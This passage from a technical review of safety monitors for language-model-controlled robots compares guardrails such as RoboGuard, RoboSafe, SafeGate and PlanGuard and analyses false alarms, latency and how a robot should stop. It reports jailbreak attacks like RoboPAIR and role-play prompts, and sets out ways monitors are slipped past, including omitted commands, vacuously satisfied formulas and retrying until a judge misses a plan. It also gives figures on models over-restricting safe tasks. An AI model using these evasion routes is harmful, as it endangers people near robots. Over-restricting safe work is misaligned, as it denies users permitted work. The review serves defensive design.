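In the second stage, a conventional program joins all the formulas with "and", converts the result into an automaton and runs the plan through it. If the automaton finishes in an accepting state, the plan goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise, the program returns the safety formulas in place of the plan. The printed algorithm can only accept or replace the whole plan, although the paper describes it as following the planner's proposal as far as safety allows. A safety formula such as "Never go to the cold store" does not specify what the robot should do instead, so the robot still needs a new plan.

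### What the theorem guarantees

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage's output always complies with the formulas from the first, whatever plan the planner proposes. The theorem does not establish that the formulas are right, and the researchers acknowledge that safety depends on how well the formulas match the designer's idea of what is safe.

Their list of robot commands shows how easily a formula can omit a command it should forbid. Besides *goto*, the robot has the command *inspect*, which examines an object and also drives the robot to the region where the object is. A formula that forbids *goto(cold_store)* does not forbid *inspect(shelf_3)*, even if the shelf is in the cold store. The language model has to cover that command in the formula too. If it doesn't, the robot can drive into the closed room even though the theorem still holds.

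The researchers' instructions for the model contain another example. To stop the robot from blocking a place *a*, they suggest the formula G(*goto(a)* → F ¬*goto(a)*), meaning that after a command to go to *a*, some other command must eventually follow. Any other command satisfies this formula, including *answer*, which sends the user a reply without moving the robot, so the robot could still block an emergency exit.

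### RoboGuard under attack

The researchers tested RoboGuard mainly against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model ignore its safety training. They chose seven harmful behaviours, such as hitting a person, blocking an emergency exit or entering a forbidden area, and phrased each in ten ways. They tried all 70 requests in three simulated environments, so each attack had 210 trials. RoboGuard's three rules were to respect privacy, not harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas.

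The strongest attack, RoboPAIR, uses a language model to rewrite a request repeatedly until the planner complies. In the last four rows of the table, it ran against the guarded robot and could adapt to RoboGuard's decisions:

| Attack | Unsafe plans executed without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request disguised as a film role | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
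| RoboPAIR, adapting to RoboGuard's decisions | – | 2.5% |
| The same, with access to the map | – | 2.9% |
| The same, with access to the formulas | – | 3.8% |
| The same, with access to both | – | 5.2% |

RoboGuard did not interfere with ten types of safe task, such as finding a chair or checking whether a door was closed. The robot completed all of them both with and without RoboGuard.

The successful attacks worked because the language model had written the wrong formulas or missed one. In some trials, for example, it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In the office environments, the share of unsafe plans executed rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the model had to write its formulas without first reasoning step by step, and to 25.7% when the researchers also made its output more random.

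In physical trials, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot received 35 harmful requests and ten safe ones. RoboPAIR succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it, and the robot completed all the safe tasks. The researchers attribute the better result than in simulation to easier scenes. Even if the 35 trials were independent, a true failure rate of up to about 8% could plausibly produce no failures.

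The planner and the grounding model were both GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Current models may refuse more of these requests and write better formulas, but they may also write more persuasive attacks. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how RoboGuard would perform today, although the proof does not depend on the model.

### RoboSafe: looking forward and back

RoboGuard depends on rules stated in advance. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guardrail in which a vision-language model writes the checks itself, as short pieces of Python code that run before each action.

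The forward check looks for hazards in the current scene. The model lists the visible objects and their properties, retrieves the three most relevant cases from a memory, and writes a condition, as code, that tests whether the next action is dangerous. For example, turning on a microwave is dangerous if there is a fork inside. If the code detects the danger, RoboSafe blocks the action.

The backward check compares the next action with the robot's recent ones. At the start of a task, the model derives three kinds of condition from the instruction:

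- A prerequisite requires one action before another, such as taking the fork out before turning the microwave on.
- An obligation requires a later action within a set number of steps, such as turning the stove off within two steps of turning it on.
- An adjacency condition requires one action to follow another immediately.

When the robot is about to break one of these conditions, RoboSafe inserts the missing action, and the robot then resumes its original plan. The obligation adds a deadline, counted in steps, to the burner rule.

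The developers tested RoboSafe on three planning agents in a simulated household. The table gives averages and includes two of the guardrails they compared. ThinkSafe uses a model to judge every action, while AgentSpec applies rules that people have written in advance:

| | No guardrail | ThinkSafe | AgentSpec | RoboSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous instructions carried out | 84.1% | 7.6% | 66.2% | 4.8% |
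| Long tasks with a safe plan | 10.0% | 6.0% | 9.3% | 36.7% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 96.2% | 24.1% | 91.2% | 89.0% |

ThinkSafe stopped most hazards but also most of the useful work. The fixed rules allowed most of the useful work but also most of the hazards. RoboSafe did well at both stopping hazards and allowing useful work, and under a jailbreak attack the robot carried out only 5.2% of the hazardous instructions. Rules about the order of actions remain hard, since almost two thirds of the long tasks still had no safe plan. The only evidence from real hardware is two demonstrations, in which a robot arm stopped before swinging a knife and before dropping a wooden cube on someone.

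RoboSafe's conditions are easy to read, but no person reviews them before they take effect. RoboSafe adds a new case to its memory if the code runs without errors, even if the condition is wrong, so a mistaken condition could influence later ones. Checking and executing an action reportedly takes 0.15 seconds, compared with 0.13 without a guardrail, but this probably excludes the time the model needs to examine the scene and write the code.

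### Task safety contracts: checking before and during the run

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* describes a third design, SafeGate, in which people write the conditions and a language model chooses which ones apply. SafeGate starts with the user's command, before any plan exists. The model looks for physical, psychological and operational hazards, and for dangerous consequences, in the task, the surroundings and what is known about the person. A program then matches each hazard to a human-written template that draws on ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots.

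Fixed rules decide what happens next. SafeGate rejects the command if a severe hazard is unpreventable. It defers the decision to a person if important information is missing or no template fits. Otherwise it authorises the command and compiles the conditions in the matching templates into a contract. For the kitchen, the contract could contain:

| Type of condition | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
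| Guard | Before a particular action | Nothing flammable is near when the robot turns the burner on |
| Invariant | In every state | The burner is never on with something flammable near it |
| Abort condition | Must never become true | There is smoke |

The guard alone has the same gap as the rule from *IS-Bench*, because the napkins arrive later. The invariant closes it.

The planner receives the contract and writes a plan. A program simulates this plan symbolically, tracking where things are, what the robot is holding, which doors are open and which devices are on. It checks the contract at every step using Z3, a solver for logical constraints. If the planner cannot repair a faulty plan within a set number of attempts, SafeGate rejects the command. While the robot carries out the plan, a monitor checks the same conditions against the real scene and halts the robot permanently if one fails.

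Each of these conditions concerns a single state, so a contract cannot directly require that the burner be turned off later. A designer can work around this by putting a guard on a later action. For example, a guard could forbid the laboratory robot to drive away from the cold store while the store's door is open. But this guard has no effect if the robot never tries to drive away.

SafeGate's developers compared it with other systems on 230 commands that they had written and labelled themselves:

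| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| SELP, which takes constraints from the command | 85.5% | 26% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% |
| GPT-4o with a safety prompt | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a safety prompt | 12.0% | 0% |

In a simulator, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks, whereas RoboGuard authorised 28 of them. This does not contradict RoboGuard's theorem. In 20 of the tasks, the hazard came from missing information, such as the unknown contents of a bottle, or from what could happen after the robot had finished, and RoboGuard's rules did not cover these cases.

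The right response to an ambiguous command is to ask a question, but SafeGate deferred only 28.3% of the ambiguous commands in the benchmark. GPT-4o deferred 91.3% of them, though it also deferred almost half of the safe commands.

All of these figures come from tests of the gate, not the contracts. The developers tried the contracts on a real robot and found them useful, but did not report how many violations the contracts caught or missed, so the case for contracts rests on their design.

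### Missing and mistranslated rules

In each of these systems, a program reliably checks the plan against conditions that may be wrong. *SafeInferCom* (2026), which uses a standard plan validator, states that its guarantee does not cover mistakes in interpreting the task, omissions from the model of the world, or failures of perception and physical execution.

Translating rules from English into formulas is a known weak point, as the tests of LabGuard's translator showed. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that force the translator to produce valid formulas, and others that ask a person for help when the translation is too uncertain. A valid formula can still have the wrong meaning. If the translator makes the rules too strict, they may contradict each other and leave no acceptable plan, and if it makes them too loose, a dangerous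 plan passes.

A plan can also pass a rule because the rule never applies, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. Suppose the laboratory robot must lock the acid cabinet after opening it, and the formula refers to the action *open_cabinet*. If the planner's name for this action is *pull_handle*, the formula's condition never occurs, and every plan satisfies the rule. A designer can catch such mistakes by testing each formula on at least one plan that it should reject.

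### When the map is wrong or missing

RoboGuard needs an accurate map. In one physical trial, an attacker told the robot to find a person and drive into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot had detected someone, RoboGuard wrote a formula that kept the robot away from that person. This works only if the person appears on the map before the robot reaches them.

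The same laboratory has since built CORE, which needs no map in advance (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026, *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*). A vision-language model examines the camera image and describes safe and unsafe areas with four terms: "on", "near", "around" and "between". A wet-floor sign makes the area around it unsafe, and a row of traffic cones makes the space between them unsafe even if a robot could fit through. Software locates these areas in the image and on the ground, and a control barrier function keeps the robot out of the unsafe ones.

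In simulation, CORE prevented the violation in 93.3% of the unsafe tasks. A version with rules written before the robot entered the building prevented it in only 16.6%, and plain obstacle avoidance prevented none. This is strong evidence for basing rules on the scene, although each figure comes from 30 runs. On a real four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 86.6% of 30 trials that included both safe and unsafe tasks. Most of the failures occurred because the software misidentified objects or put areas in the wrong place.

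The vision-language model is also slow. It took an average of 4.1 seconds per image, and some failures in simulation occurred because it recognised the hazard too late. At top speed, the laboratory robot would travel 4.9 m in 4.1 seconds. It could use such a model to notice the sign on the cold-store door from far down the corridor, but would need a faster monitor to detect a person stepping out of a room.

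### A safe plan carried out unsafely

A plan can satisfy every rule and still go wrong when the robot carries it out. Kim and colleagues stress that a formally verified plan does not guarantee safe contact. The plan "Carry box 12 to room 214", for example, doesn't specify how hard the gripper should squeeze. A plan may also depend on opening a cabinet door that turns out to be jammed. Monitors closer to the motors have to handle these hazards.

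Some robots have no fixed plan to check. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which a language model writes a program to control the robot. Such a program can contain loops that respond to what the robot senses, so the order of the robot's actions may be unknown until the program runs. The monitor can test some possible sequences in a simulator, but it also has to run the automaton while the robot operates.

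The automaton needs to track what has happened rather than what the robot has attempted. If the robot's gripper slips while turning off the burner, an automaton that reads only commands will move to "clear" while the burner is still on, and will then allow the next step, putting down the napkins. For the laboratory robot, the builder could fit a contact switch to the cold-store door and have the automaton record the door as closed only when the switch registers contact.

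## Judging a plan with a learned model

Suppose somebody asks the laboratory robot to put dry ice in a steel flask, screw on the lid and take the flask to room 214. Dry ice turns into gas as it warms, so the closed flask may burst. The robot is allowed to handle dry ice and to close flasks, so a monitor with written rules will approve the plan unless someone thought to write a rule against closing a flask that contains dry ice.

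A learned judge is a model that receives a plan, usually with a picture of the surroundings, and judges the plan's safety from what it has learned about objects and how they affect each other. A designer needs one when the hazard depends on what the objects are and how the steps interact, and nobody has written a rule for it. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes household tasks like this, where the instruction sounds neutral and the danger appears only as the robot changes the scene. A learned judge has no proof like RoboGuard's, so the argument for using it depends on its error rates.

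### PlanGuard: learning from matched pairs

PlanGuard, the detector Chen and colleagues built for hazards like napkins beside a stove, judges a complete plan before the robot starts. To train it, they created pairs of tasks by combining 28 kinds of scene with 12 kinds of hazard. The tasks in each pair differ only in the instruction or in one detail of the surroundings, and that difference introduces the hazard. This makes it harder for a model to succeed with a shortcut such as treating every kitchen as dangerous.

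Six planners of three types then wrote plans for these tasks. Three AI models judged each plan safe or unsafe, and the majority verdict became its label. When experts relabelled a random 1% of the training plans without seeing the models' verdicts, they agreed with the majority 96% of the time, so about 4% of the training labels are probably wrong.

The training set has 13,692 plans. The test set has another 1,992, half of them safe, and experts reviewed every label. About a quarter of the test plans resemble the training data. The rest involve scenes, hazards or a planner absent from it.

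PlanGuard has two versions, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, which is small for a current model. Both first learned from the labelled plans. They then wrote their own verdicts, and training moved their word-by-word probabilities towards those of a 27-billion-parameter teacher. Where a small model still preferred the wrong verdict, it learned from a complete answer by the teacher. Most of the improvement came from the labelled plans, which raised the smaller version's accuracy from 57.5% to 79.4%. Training with the teacher added less than three percentage points. PlanGuard gives its verdict before its explanation, so a robot that needs only the verdict doesn't have to wait for the explanation.

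### What kind of mistakes the judges make

The main competitor was *EMBGuard* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), which judges one action at a time from a picture. In its example, watering a plant that stands above a power strip is risky, but moving the power strip is not. Chen and colleagues applied EMBGuard to whole plans by running it on every step and calling the plan unsafe if it flagged any of them.

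They report only accuracy and the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe plans that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right. Because the test set is balanced, these two numbers are enough to work out the last two columns of this table:

| Detector | Accuracy | Unsafe plans caught | Safe plans stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanGuard, 2 billion parameters | 87.2% | 87% | 13% |
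| PlanGuard, 0.8 billion parameters | 82.2% | 82% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 68% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.5% | 86% | 27% |
| EMBGuard, step by step | 60.9% | 87% | 65% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 have almost the same accuracy, but GPT-5.5 missed more unsafe plans, almost a third of them, while Claude stopped three times as many safe ones. EMBGuard caught as many unsafe plans as the larger PlanGuard, and its low accuracy comes entirely from false alarms. Judging each step separately makes false alarms more likely, because any step can trigger one. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of safe steps would stop 65% of safe ten-step plans if its errors were independent.

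The larger PlanGuard also raised more false alarms on unfamiliar hazards, stopping 18% of safe plans, compared with 9% when the plans resembled its training data. It caught about 88% of unsafe plans in both parts of the test.

These figures may overstate how well all the detectors perform. The experts removed test plans whose label they could not settle, but a working robot will also produce unclear plans. The pictures were also synthetic, and nobody has reported a test of PlanGuard on a physical robot.

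### What the judge gains from the whole plan

The main test doesn't isolate the value of seeing the whole plan, because PlanGuard and EMBGuard also had different training. Chen and colleagues therefore made a diagnostic set of 50 ordinary tasks, each with one safe and one unsafe plan. As in the napkin example, each step of an unsafe plan looks harmless by itself. They ran the larger PlanGuard on these 100 plans in two ways:

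| Input | Accuracy | Unsafe plans caught | Safe plans stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step separately | 56% | 30 of 50 | 24 of 50 |
| The whole plan | 67% | 44 of 50 | 27 of 50 |

PlanGuard caught many more of the hazards when it saw the whole plan than when it saw single steps, but it was no better at recognising safe plans and stopped more than half of them. Some of the gap may also come from its training, since it learned from whole plans and single steps were unfamiliar input. Guessing would give 50%, so its score of 67% is modest for the kind of hazard it is meant to detect.

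### Why most alarms would be false

Half of the plans in these tests were unsafe. A useful robot's planner would produce unsafe plans far less often, so if the monitor's error rates stayed the same, a larger share of its alarms would be false.

The larger PlanGuard caught roughly 87% of unsafe plans (its sensitivity) and passed roughly 87% of safe ones (its specificity). If a judge had rates of exactly 87% and 1 plan in 100 were unsafe (an invented figure), then in 10,000 plans it would catch 87 of the 100 unsafe ones and miss 13. It would also stop 13% of the 9,900 safe plans, or 1,287, so about 94% of its 1,374 alarms would be false.

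If the laboratory robot ran 100 errands a day, it would have about one unsafe plan and 13 false alarms daily. The people handling these alarms would probably soon approve the flagged plans without looking.

In general, if *u* is the share of plans that are unsafe, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the share of safe plans that the judge stops, the share of alarms that are false is

(1 − *u*)*f* / (*us* + (1 − *u*)*f*)

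Changing the assumptions one at a time shows which ones matter:

| Unsafe plans | Sensitivity | Specificity | Caught, of 10,000 plans | Safe plans stopped | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 87% | 87% | 4,350 | 650 | 13% |
| 1 in 10 | 87% | 87% | 870 | 1,170 | 57% |
| 1 in 100 | 87% | 87% | 87 | 1,287 | 94% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 87% | 87% | 9 | 1,299 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 87% | 99 | 1,287 | 93% |
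| 1 in 100 | 87% | 99% | 87 | 99 | 53% |

The share of alarms that are false depends mainly on how rare unsafe plans are and on the model's specificity. Raising the sensitivity to 99% hardly changes this share. A better planner increases it because there are fewer unsafe plans for the model to detect.

The calculation also assumes that the judge catches the same share of unsafe plans on the robot as in the test. That is probably optimistic, because a good planner's remaining unsafe plans are likely to be subtle, and a judge built on a similar model may overlook the same hazards.

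Choi and colleagues found the same effect in a simulator, where they showed models the steps of household tasks one at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 88% of the risky steps, but only 22% of its alarms were right.

### Making false alarms affordable

A judge can be worth having even if 94% of its alarms are false. In the example, it passes 8,626 plans, of which 13 are unsafe, so the risk per plan falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 660. Whether the false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after each one. They are a nuisance if every alarm calls a person, but 13 a day may be tolerable if the robot is waiting at its dock and an alarm only makes the planner write another plan.

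A planner that can retry without limit will eventually get an unsafe plan past the judge. If the judge misses 13% of unsafe plans and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of three unsafe versions passes is 34%. The designer should therefore limit the number of attempts and have the system call a person if the last one fails.

A good explanation helps the planner fix the problem. Choi and colleagues gave planning models a warning just before a risky step and checked whether they chose a suitable remedy. The models did so 90.4% of the time when the warning named both the hazard and the type of risk correctly, and 28.4% of the time when both were wrong. If an alarm comes without a correct reason, the planner may therefore produce a new plan that still contains the hazard.

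The designer can also send the stopped plans to a second judge. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, it would reduce the 1,287 false alarms to 167, but would also release 11 of the 87 unsafe plans. About 69% of the remaining alarms would still be false. The designer can instead use the judge only where hazards are more common, such as for errands with an object the robot has never carried. If 1 in 10 of those plans is unsafe, the share of alarms that are false drops to 57%.

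Making the judge less sensitive is a poor remedy by itself. If the judge had GPT-5.5's error rates from the PlanGuard test, about 93% of its alarms would still be false, and it would miss 32 unsafe plans instead of 13.

### Knowing that an action is dangerous and planning around it

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planners that know which actions are dangerous also apply that knowledge in long plans. If they do, a robot might not need a separate judge. Nine language models first judged 1,000 single actions, such as wiping a stove burner that may or may not be hot. They then planned 243 household tasks, with an average of 96 objects and 12 possible hazards in each scene. The models received exact written descriptions, so errors in perception could not explain their mistakes.

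| Model | Unsafe single actions recognised | Tasks completed safely, basic prompt | Tasks completed safely, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 35.8% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% | 25.1% | 53.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 15.6% | 31.3% |

Part of this drop occurs because errors compound over several hazards. A model that handles each hazard correctly 91.8% of the time, as Qwen3-32B did with single actions, would get through twelve independent hazards only 36% of the time. But the same calculation gives 91% for Gemini, and with the basic prompt only 37.5% of its plans were free of hazards. So Gemini evidently could recognise many of the hazards that it failed to plan around.

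The best prompts added examples of safe plans and written safety guidelines. For Gemini and Claude, they also told the model to look for hazards in its own plan and revise it. This review raised the share of Claude's plans without a hazard from 60.9% to 72.4%, while the share of tasks it completed fell from 82.3% to 78.6%. GPT-5 mini's plans also became safer, but its completion rate fell much further, from 79.8% to 60.9%. CAPSafe measures how well models write plans rather than how well they judge other planners' plans, but the gains from a review suggest that a separate check is worthwhile.

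In 62% of the tasks that Gemini finished unsafely after its review, the hazard was something it left in an unsafe state, such as an open fridge or a burner still on. A written rule such as "a burner turned on is later turned off" reliably catches this kind of hazard. The judge is more useful for hazards that no such rule describes.

### The ASIMOV benchmarks

Google DeepMind has built a series of tests for the common sense that a judge needs. The first, ASIMOV, appeared with *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). It contains questions about pictures and written scenarios, some based on real injury reports. The score is the share of a model's yes-or-no verdicts that match people's judgements (*Gemini Robotics*, 2025). Google DeepMind also used the benchmark to improve "constitutions", sets of general rules in plain language that guide a robot's model. Automatically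 amending one model-written constitution raised the score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) describes the three parts of the second version: written accounts of injuries, videos of injuries, and images that test whether a model respects physical limits. The benchmark draws on a source of about 500,000 injury reports a year, which helps it cover rare accidents. In *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues give the examples of a box that may be too heavy to lift and a hot cup of coffee that nobody should hand to a child. Like the danger from the hot pan, the danger from the coffee is hard to express as a threshold on a sensor.

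ASIMOV-Agentic followed in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes it as a test of whether a model refuses unsafe requests to the software that moves the robot, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. These tasks are closer to a monitor's job than answering questions about a picture.

A high score on any of these tests would not show the designer how often the model gives needless warnings, because agreement with people and accuracy both combine them with missed hazards in a single figure.

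### Newer models still stop too much

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the two kinds of error separately and includes more recent models. The benchmark has 1,092 questions about a single image and 540 about a sequence of images from a task in progress. For each question, the model must choose whether to go ahead, go ahead with precautions, refuse or ask a question. For sequences, it can also choose to recover from a failure by itself or call a person. An answer counts as fully correct only if it also identifies the risk and proposes a workable next action.

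Claude Opus 5.5 did best, answering 56.1% of the single-image questions and 61.5% of the sequence questions fully correctly. In the sequences, it went ahead in 3.4% of the cases that called for caution, but restricted 42.1% of the tasks that were safe to continue. For GPT-6 Astra, these figures were 7.0% and 26.3%. When GPT-6 Astra correctly chose to go ahead with precautions and identified the risk, it still proposed inadequate handling 27.1% of the time.

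GPT-5.5 appears in both this benchmark and the PlanGuard test. It stopped 9% of safe plans in the PlanGuard test but restricted 53% of safe tasks in this benchmark's single-image questions. The two tests use different questions, and this benchmark counts a needless precaution as a restriction, but the difference is still too large for a designer to rely on either figure. A designer needs a false-alarm rate measured on the robot's own errands.

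Cui and colleagues also trained two small models on 40,000 examples. Both became more accurate overall, and neither allowed any sequence that called for caution, but each restricted 71.9% of the safe sequences. Training a judge to be safer can therefore make it much less permissive.

### Checking again as the scene changes

A verdict given at the dock may be out of date by the time the robot arrives, because someone may have switched on a hotplate or opened a bottle in the meantime. A camera at the dock also can't show what is in room 214, and Choi and colleagues warn that their detector will miss a lit stove outside the picture.

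The judge therefore has to check again during the errand, and images from earlier in the run help it. When Cui and colleagues removed the earlier images, the share of fully correct responses by GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 57.4% to 43.1%. Putting them in the wrong order lowered the share almost as much. Weaker models made little use of the order.

Consulting a large model many times a second is impractical, so some systems use it to write a fast check instead. *Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot carrying a lobster to the stove in a pan. A vision-language model turns the task into conditions on simple geometric shapes that the software can track in the camera image. One condition detects failure by checking the distance between the lobster and the pan, which becomes large if the lobster has fallen out. Another helps prevent failure by checking the pan's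 tilt, which the robot can correct before the lobster slides.

The code makes no further calls to the model during monitoring, but Dong and colleagues note that it misses failures without visible movement. For the laboratory robot, it could detect a tilting flask but not rising gas pressure inside the flask.

Dong and colleagues distinguish three ways such supervision can fail: the condition may not cover the failure, the check may come too late, or the robot may have no way left to recover. The AESOP system addresses the last two. A fast detector on the robot flags anything unusual, and a slower language model then chooses a fallback, such as landing a drone at a different site. While the language model runs, the controller keeps the robot where every fallback is still possible. AESOP brought the robot to safety in every test scenario, far more often than a planner that did not account for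 the model's delay.

### Reasoning time and reaction time

More reasoning often improves a verdict, but the world keeps moving in the meantime. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, point out that a delay can make a correct safety decision useless. At top speed, the laboratory robot would cover these distances while it waited for an answer:

| Model | Response time | Distance at 1.2 m/s |
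|---|---|---|
| EMBGuard, 2 billion parameters | 0.54 s | 0.64 m |
| EMBGuard, 4 billion parameters | 0.72 s | 0.86 m |
| Anthropic's Fable, medium reasoning effort | 5.8 s | 7 m |
| Anthropic's Fable, higher reasoning effort | 51.9 s | 62 m |

The Fable times come from *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), in which eight models steered a robot through simulated city streets. In one version the simulation paused while the model computed its next move, and in the other it kept running. The robot reached its destination in more than 90% of runs in both versions. But when the simulation kept running, collisions rose from 3.3 to 40.7 per run, and the share of runs that were both successful and free of safety incidents fell from 19.8% to 0.7%.

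About 84% of those collisions happened while the model was choosing its next move, and many people might walk around a waiting robot. The number of collisions during the robot's own movements is a more useful measure for a moving robot. It rose from 3.3 to 6.4 per run as the models acted on outdated images. More reasoning reduced these collisions slightly, to 5.9, but raised the total from 40.7 to 62.0 because the robot spent longer waiting among moving people and vehicles.

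Xu and colleagues tested models that drive a robot with no faster controller underneath. A plan monitor can avoid much of the conflict by using the slow judge only when there is time and leaving sudden hazards to the faster monitors. Before the laboratory robot leaves its dock, the judge can spend a minute on the dry ice. During the drive, it can examine the next step while the robot carries out the current one.

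The judge's approval should also expire. The builder could require the judge to list the facts its verdict depends on, such as that the flask has a vented lid and the hotplate in room 214 is off. Where a sensor can measure such a fact, a small program can keep checking it and withdraw the approval as soon as the fact changes or the reading is too old. The robot then goes no further than the next place where it can wait safely, and the judge reviews the plan again. If no sensor can confirm from the corridor that the hotplate is off, the approval should cover the plan only up to the door of room 214.

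## Deciding what each monitor does and which one prevails

If the judge withdraws its approval while the laboratory robot is driving towards room 214, the robot must respond within the next second, and stopping immediately is only one option. An independent monitor may flag a different problem at the same moment and require a different response. The builder therefore has to decide in advance what each monitor does when it flags a problem, and which one prevails when they conflict.

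### From a new plan to a power cut

The table lists the interventions roughly from mildest to strongest, with times for the laboratory robot starting at its top speed of 1.2 m/s:

| Intervention | Time needed | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a new plan | Seconds to a minute | The planner, the messages to and from it, and somewhere safe to wait |
| Slow down to 0.4 m/s | 1.0 s | The motor controller and the wheel-speed sensors |
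| Edit the command | 0.2 s before the wheels start to respond | The main controller, which must keep sending commands, and the motor controller |
| Follow a stored escape path | About 6 s to stop-start 2 m in reverse at 0.4 m/s, once stationary | Motors, steering, battery, position estimate and a clear path |
| Stop under control | 1.4 s | The motor controller and its power supply |
| Cut the power | 1.4 s | The relay and the brakes |
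| Call a person | Seconds if someone is already watching, otherwise minutes | The communication link, and a person who is free to respond |

Milder interventions depend on more parts working. Only the planner can produce a new plan, and it may be the faulty part, whereas cutting the power takes only a relay and a brake. A monitor that starts with a mild intervention, such as Synergistic Simplex's request to recompute, needs a stronger one in reserve and enough distance left to use it.

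In the closed cold store, stopping the robot from top speed by cutting the power takes 96 cm. If the monitor first requests a soft stop from the main controller, as in Kane and Koopman's scheme, and waits half a second to check that the robot is slowing, it has to start 60 cm earlier, at a distance of 1.56 m. If it also gives the planner five seconds to find another errand before requesting the soft stop, it has to start at 7.56 m.

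When a person is walking towards the robot, waiting adds much more to the distance needed, because the gap closes at 2.8 m/s. Waiting half a second raises that distance from 3.20 m to 4.60 m. A builder might use all three stages for doors and go straight to the hard stop for anyone who appears at close range.

Masson distinguishes actions, which change the robot's state, from interlocks, which prevent a change. An interlock that keeps an arm folded or a gripper closed takes effect at once, with no braking distance, because nothing has to move. However, the robot stays in the warning state, one step from harm, for as long as the interlock is needed.

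### When stopping does harm

A two-legged robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. An arm without brakes sags and may drop what it holds. Cutting power to such machines is itself hazardous, so their hard stop has to be a movement, such as crouching or lowering the load.

A wheeled robot stays upright without power, but it can still pin someone, as in most of the accidents that Malm and colleagues studied. If power is cut while the laboratory robot is pressing a colleague against a door frame, its brakes hold it there and nobody can push it away. The builder could add a hand lever that releases the brakes. The robot could also back off a few centimetres to free a person in front of it, but that would injure anyone behind or underneath it.

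A robot that moves after hitting someone can cause further harm, as a crash in San Francisco showed. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, which also hit her. The driverless car then moved forward to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), according to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In its own summary, Cruise explains that the car had classified the impact as a side collision rather than a frontal one.

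Pulling over after a scrape along the side is sensible because it clears the lane, but it was the worst option available with a person under the car. Cruise's fallbacks for malfunctions, which the engineering consultancy Exponent describes in an appendix to the report, also tended to clear the road. A car with degraded performance would pull over to the side. One that had lost part of its main driving system would slow gradually and steer away from places such as intersections. Only a total loss of that system led to a quick stop in the lane, which was the crudest of these responses but would have been the best for the pedestrian.

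A remote person is more useful for deciding what happens after a stop than for making the robot stop. In the Cruise accident, calling a person did not help in time. Cruise's remote staff receive the first report of any accident, and according to an employee's notes, one of them saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel was unable to interview these staff. Exponent cites research in which attentive drivers took 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to respond to a hazard they expected, and roughly 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected one at night. At top speed, the laboratory robot travels 2.4 to 3.6 m in 2 to 3 seconds.

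A reasonable rule for the laboratory robot is that after any contact with a person, its wheels stay still until somebody has looked around and under it. If staying still is hurting the person, somebody can use the hand-operated brake release.

### Rules that pull in opposite directions

Most disagreements between monitors are easy to resolve. If one monitor allows up to 0.8 m/s and another up to 0.4 m/s, the robot can drive at 0.4 m/s and satisfy both. Each monitor permits a range of speeds, and the robot needs a speed that lies in every range. Upper limits alone never conflict, since standing still satisfies them all. Two monitors conflict when one's minimum is higher than the other's maximum.

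In Masson's example of a car in a tight queue, the gap in front sets a maximum speed and the gap behind sets a minimum, and these limits can conflict. She points out that such a conflict can create a new hazard or a new way for a known hazard to occur. If a model checker finds this conflict at design time, a reasonable choice is to make the car brake only as hard as the gap in front requires, which gives the driver behind the most time to react.

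When a person is in the doorway of the closed cold store, stopping should take priority over leaving for the laboratory robot, because it could hit the person within a second, while the danger from standing in the spill probably grows more slowly. The rule about leaving should stay active while the robot waits. The robot can ask the person to step aside, then drive out once the doorway is free.

The designer can write such choices as a fixed order. In SafeGate, the system from *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, a program checks a list of rules in order and applies the first one that fits. It rejects a command for an unpreventable hazard before it considers missing facts, so the system doesn't ask the user about a command it will refuse anyway. The same findings always lead to the same decision, and the system records which rule it applied.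 But a language model produces the findings, so the fixed order doesn't make the whole system predictable.

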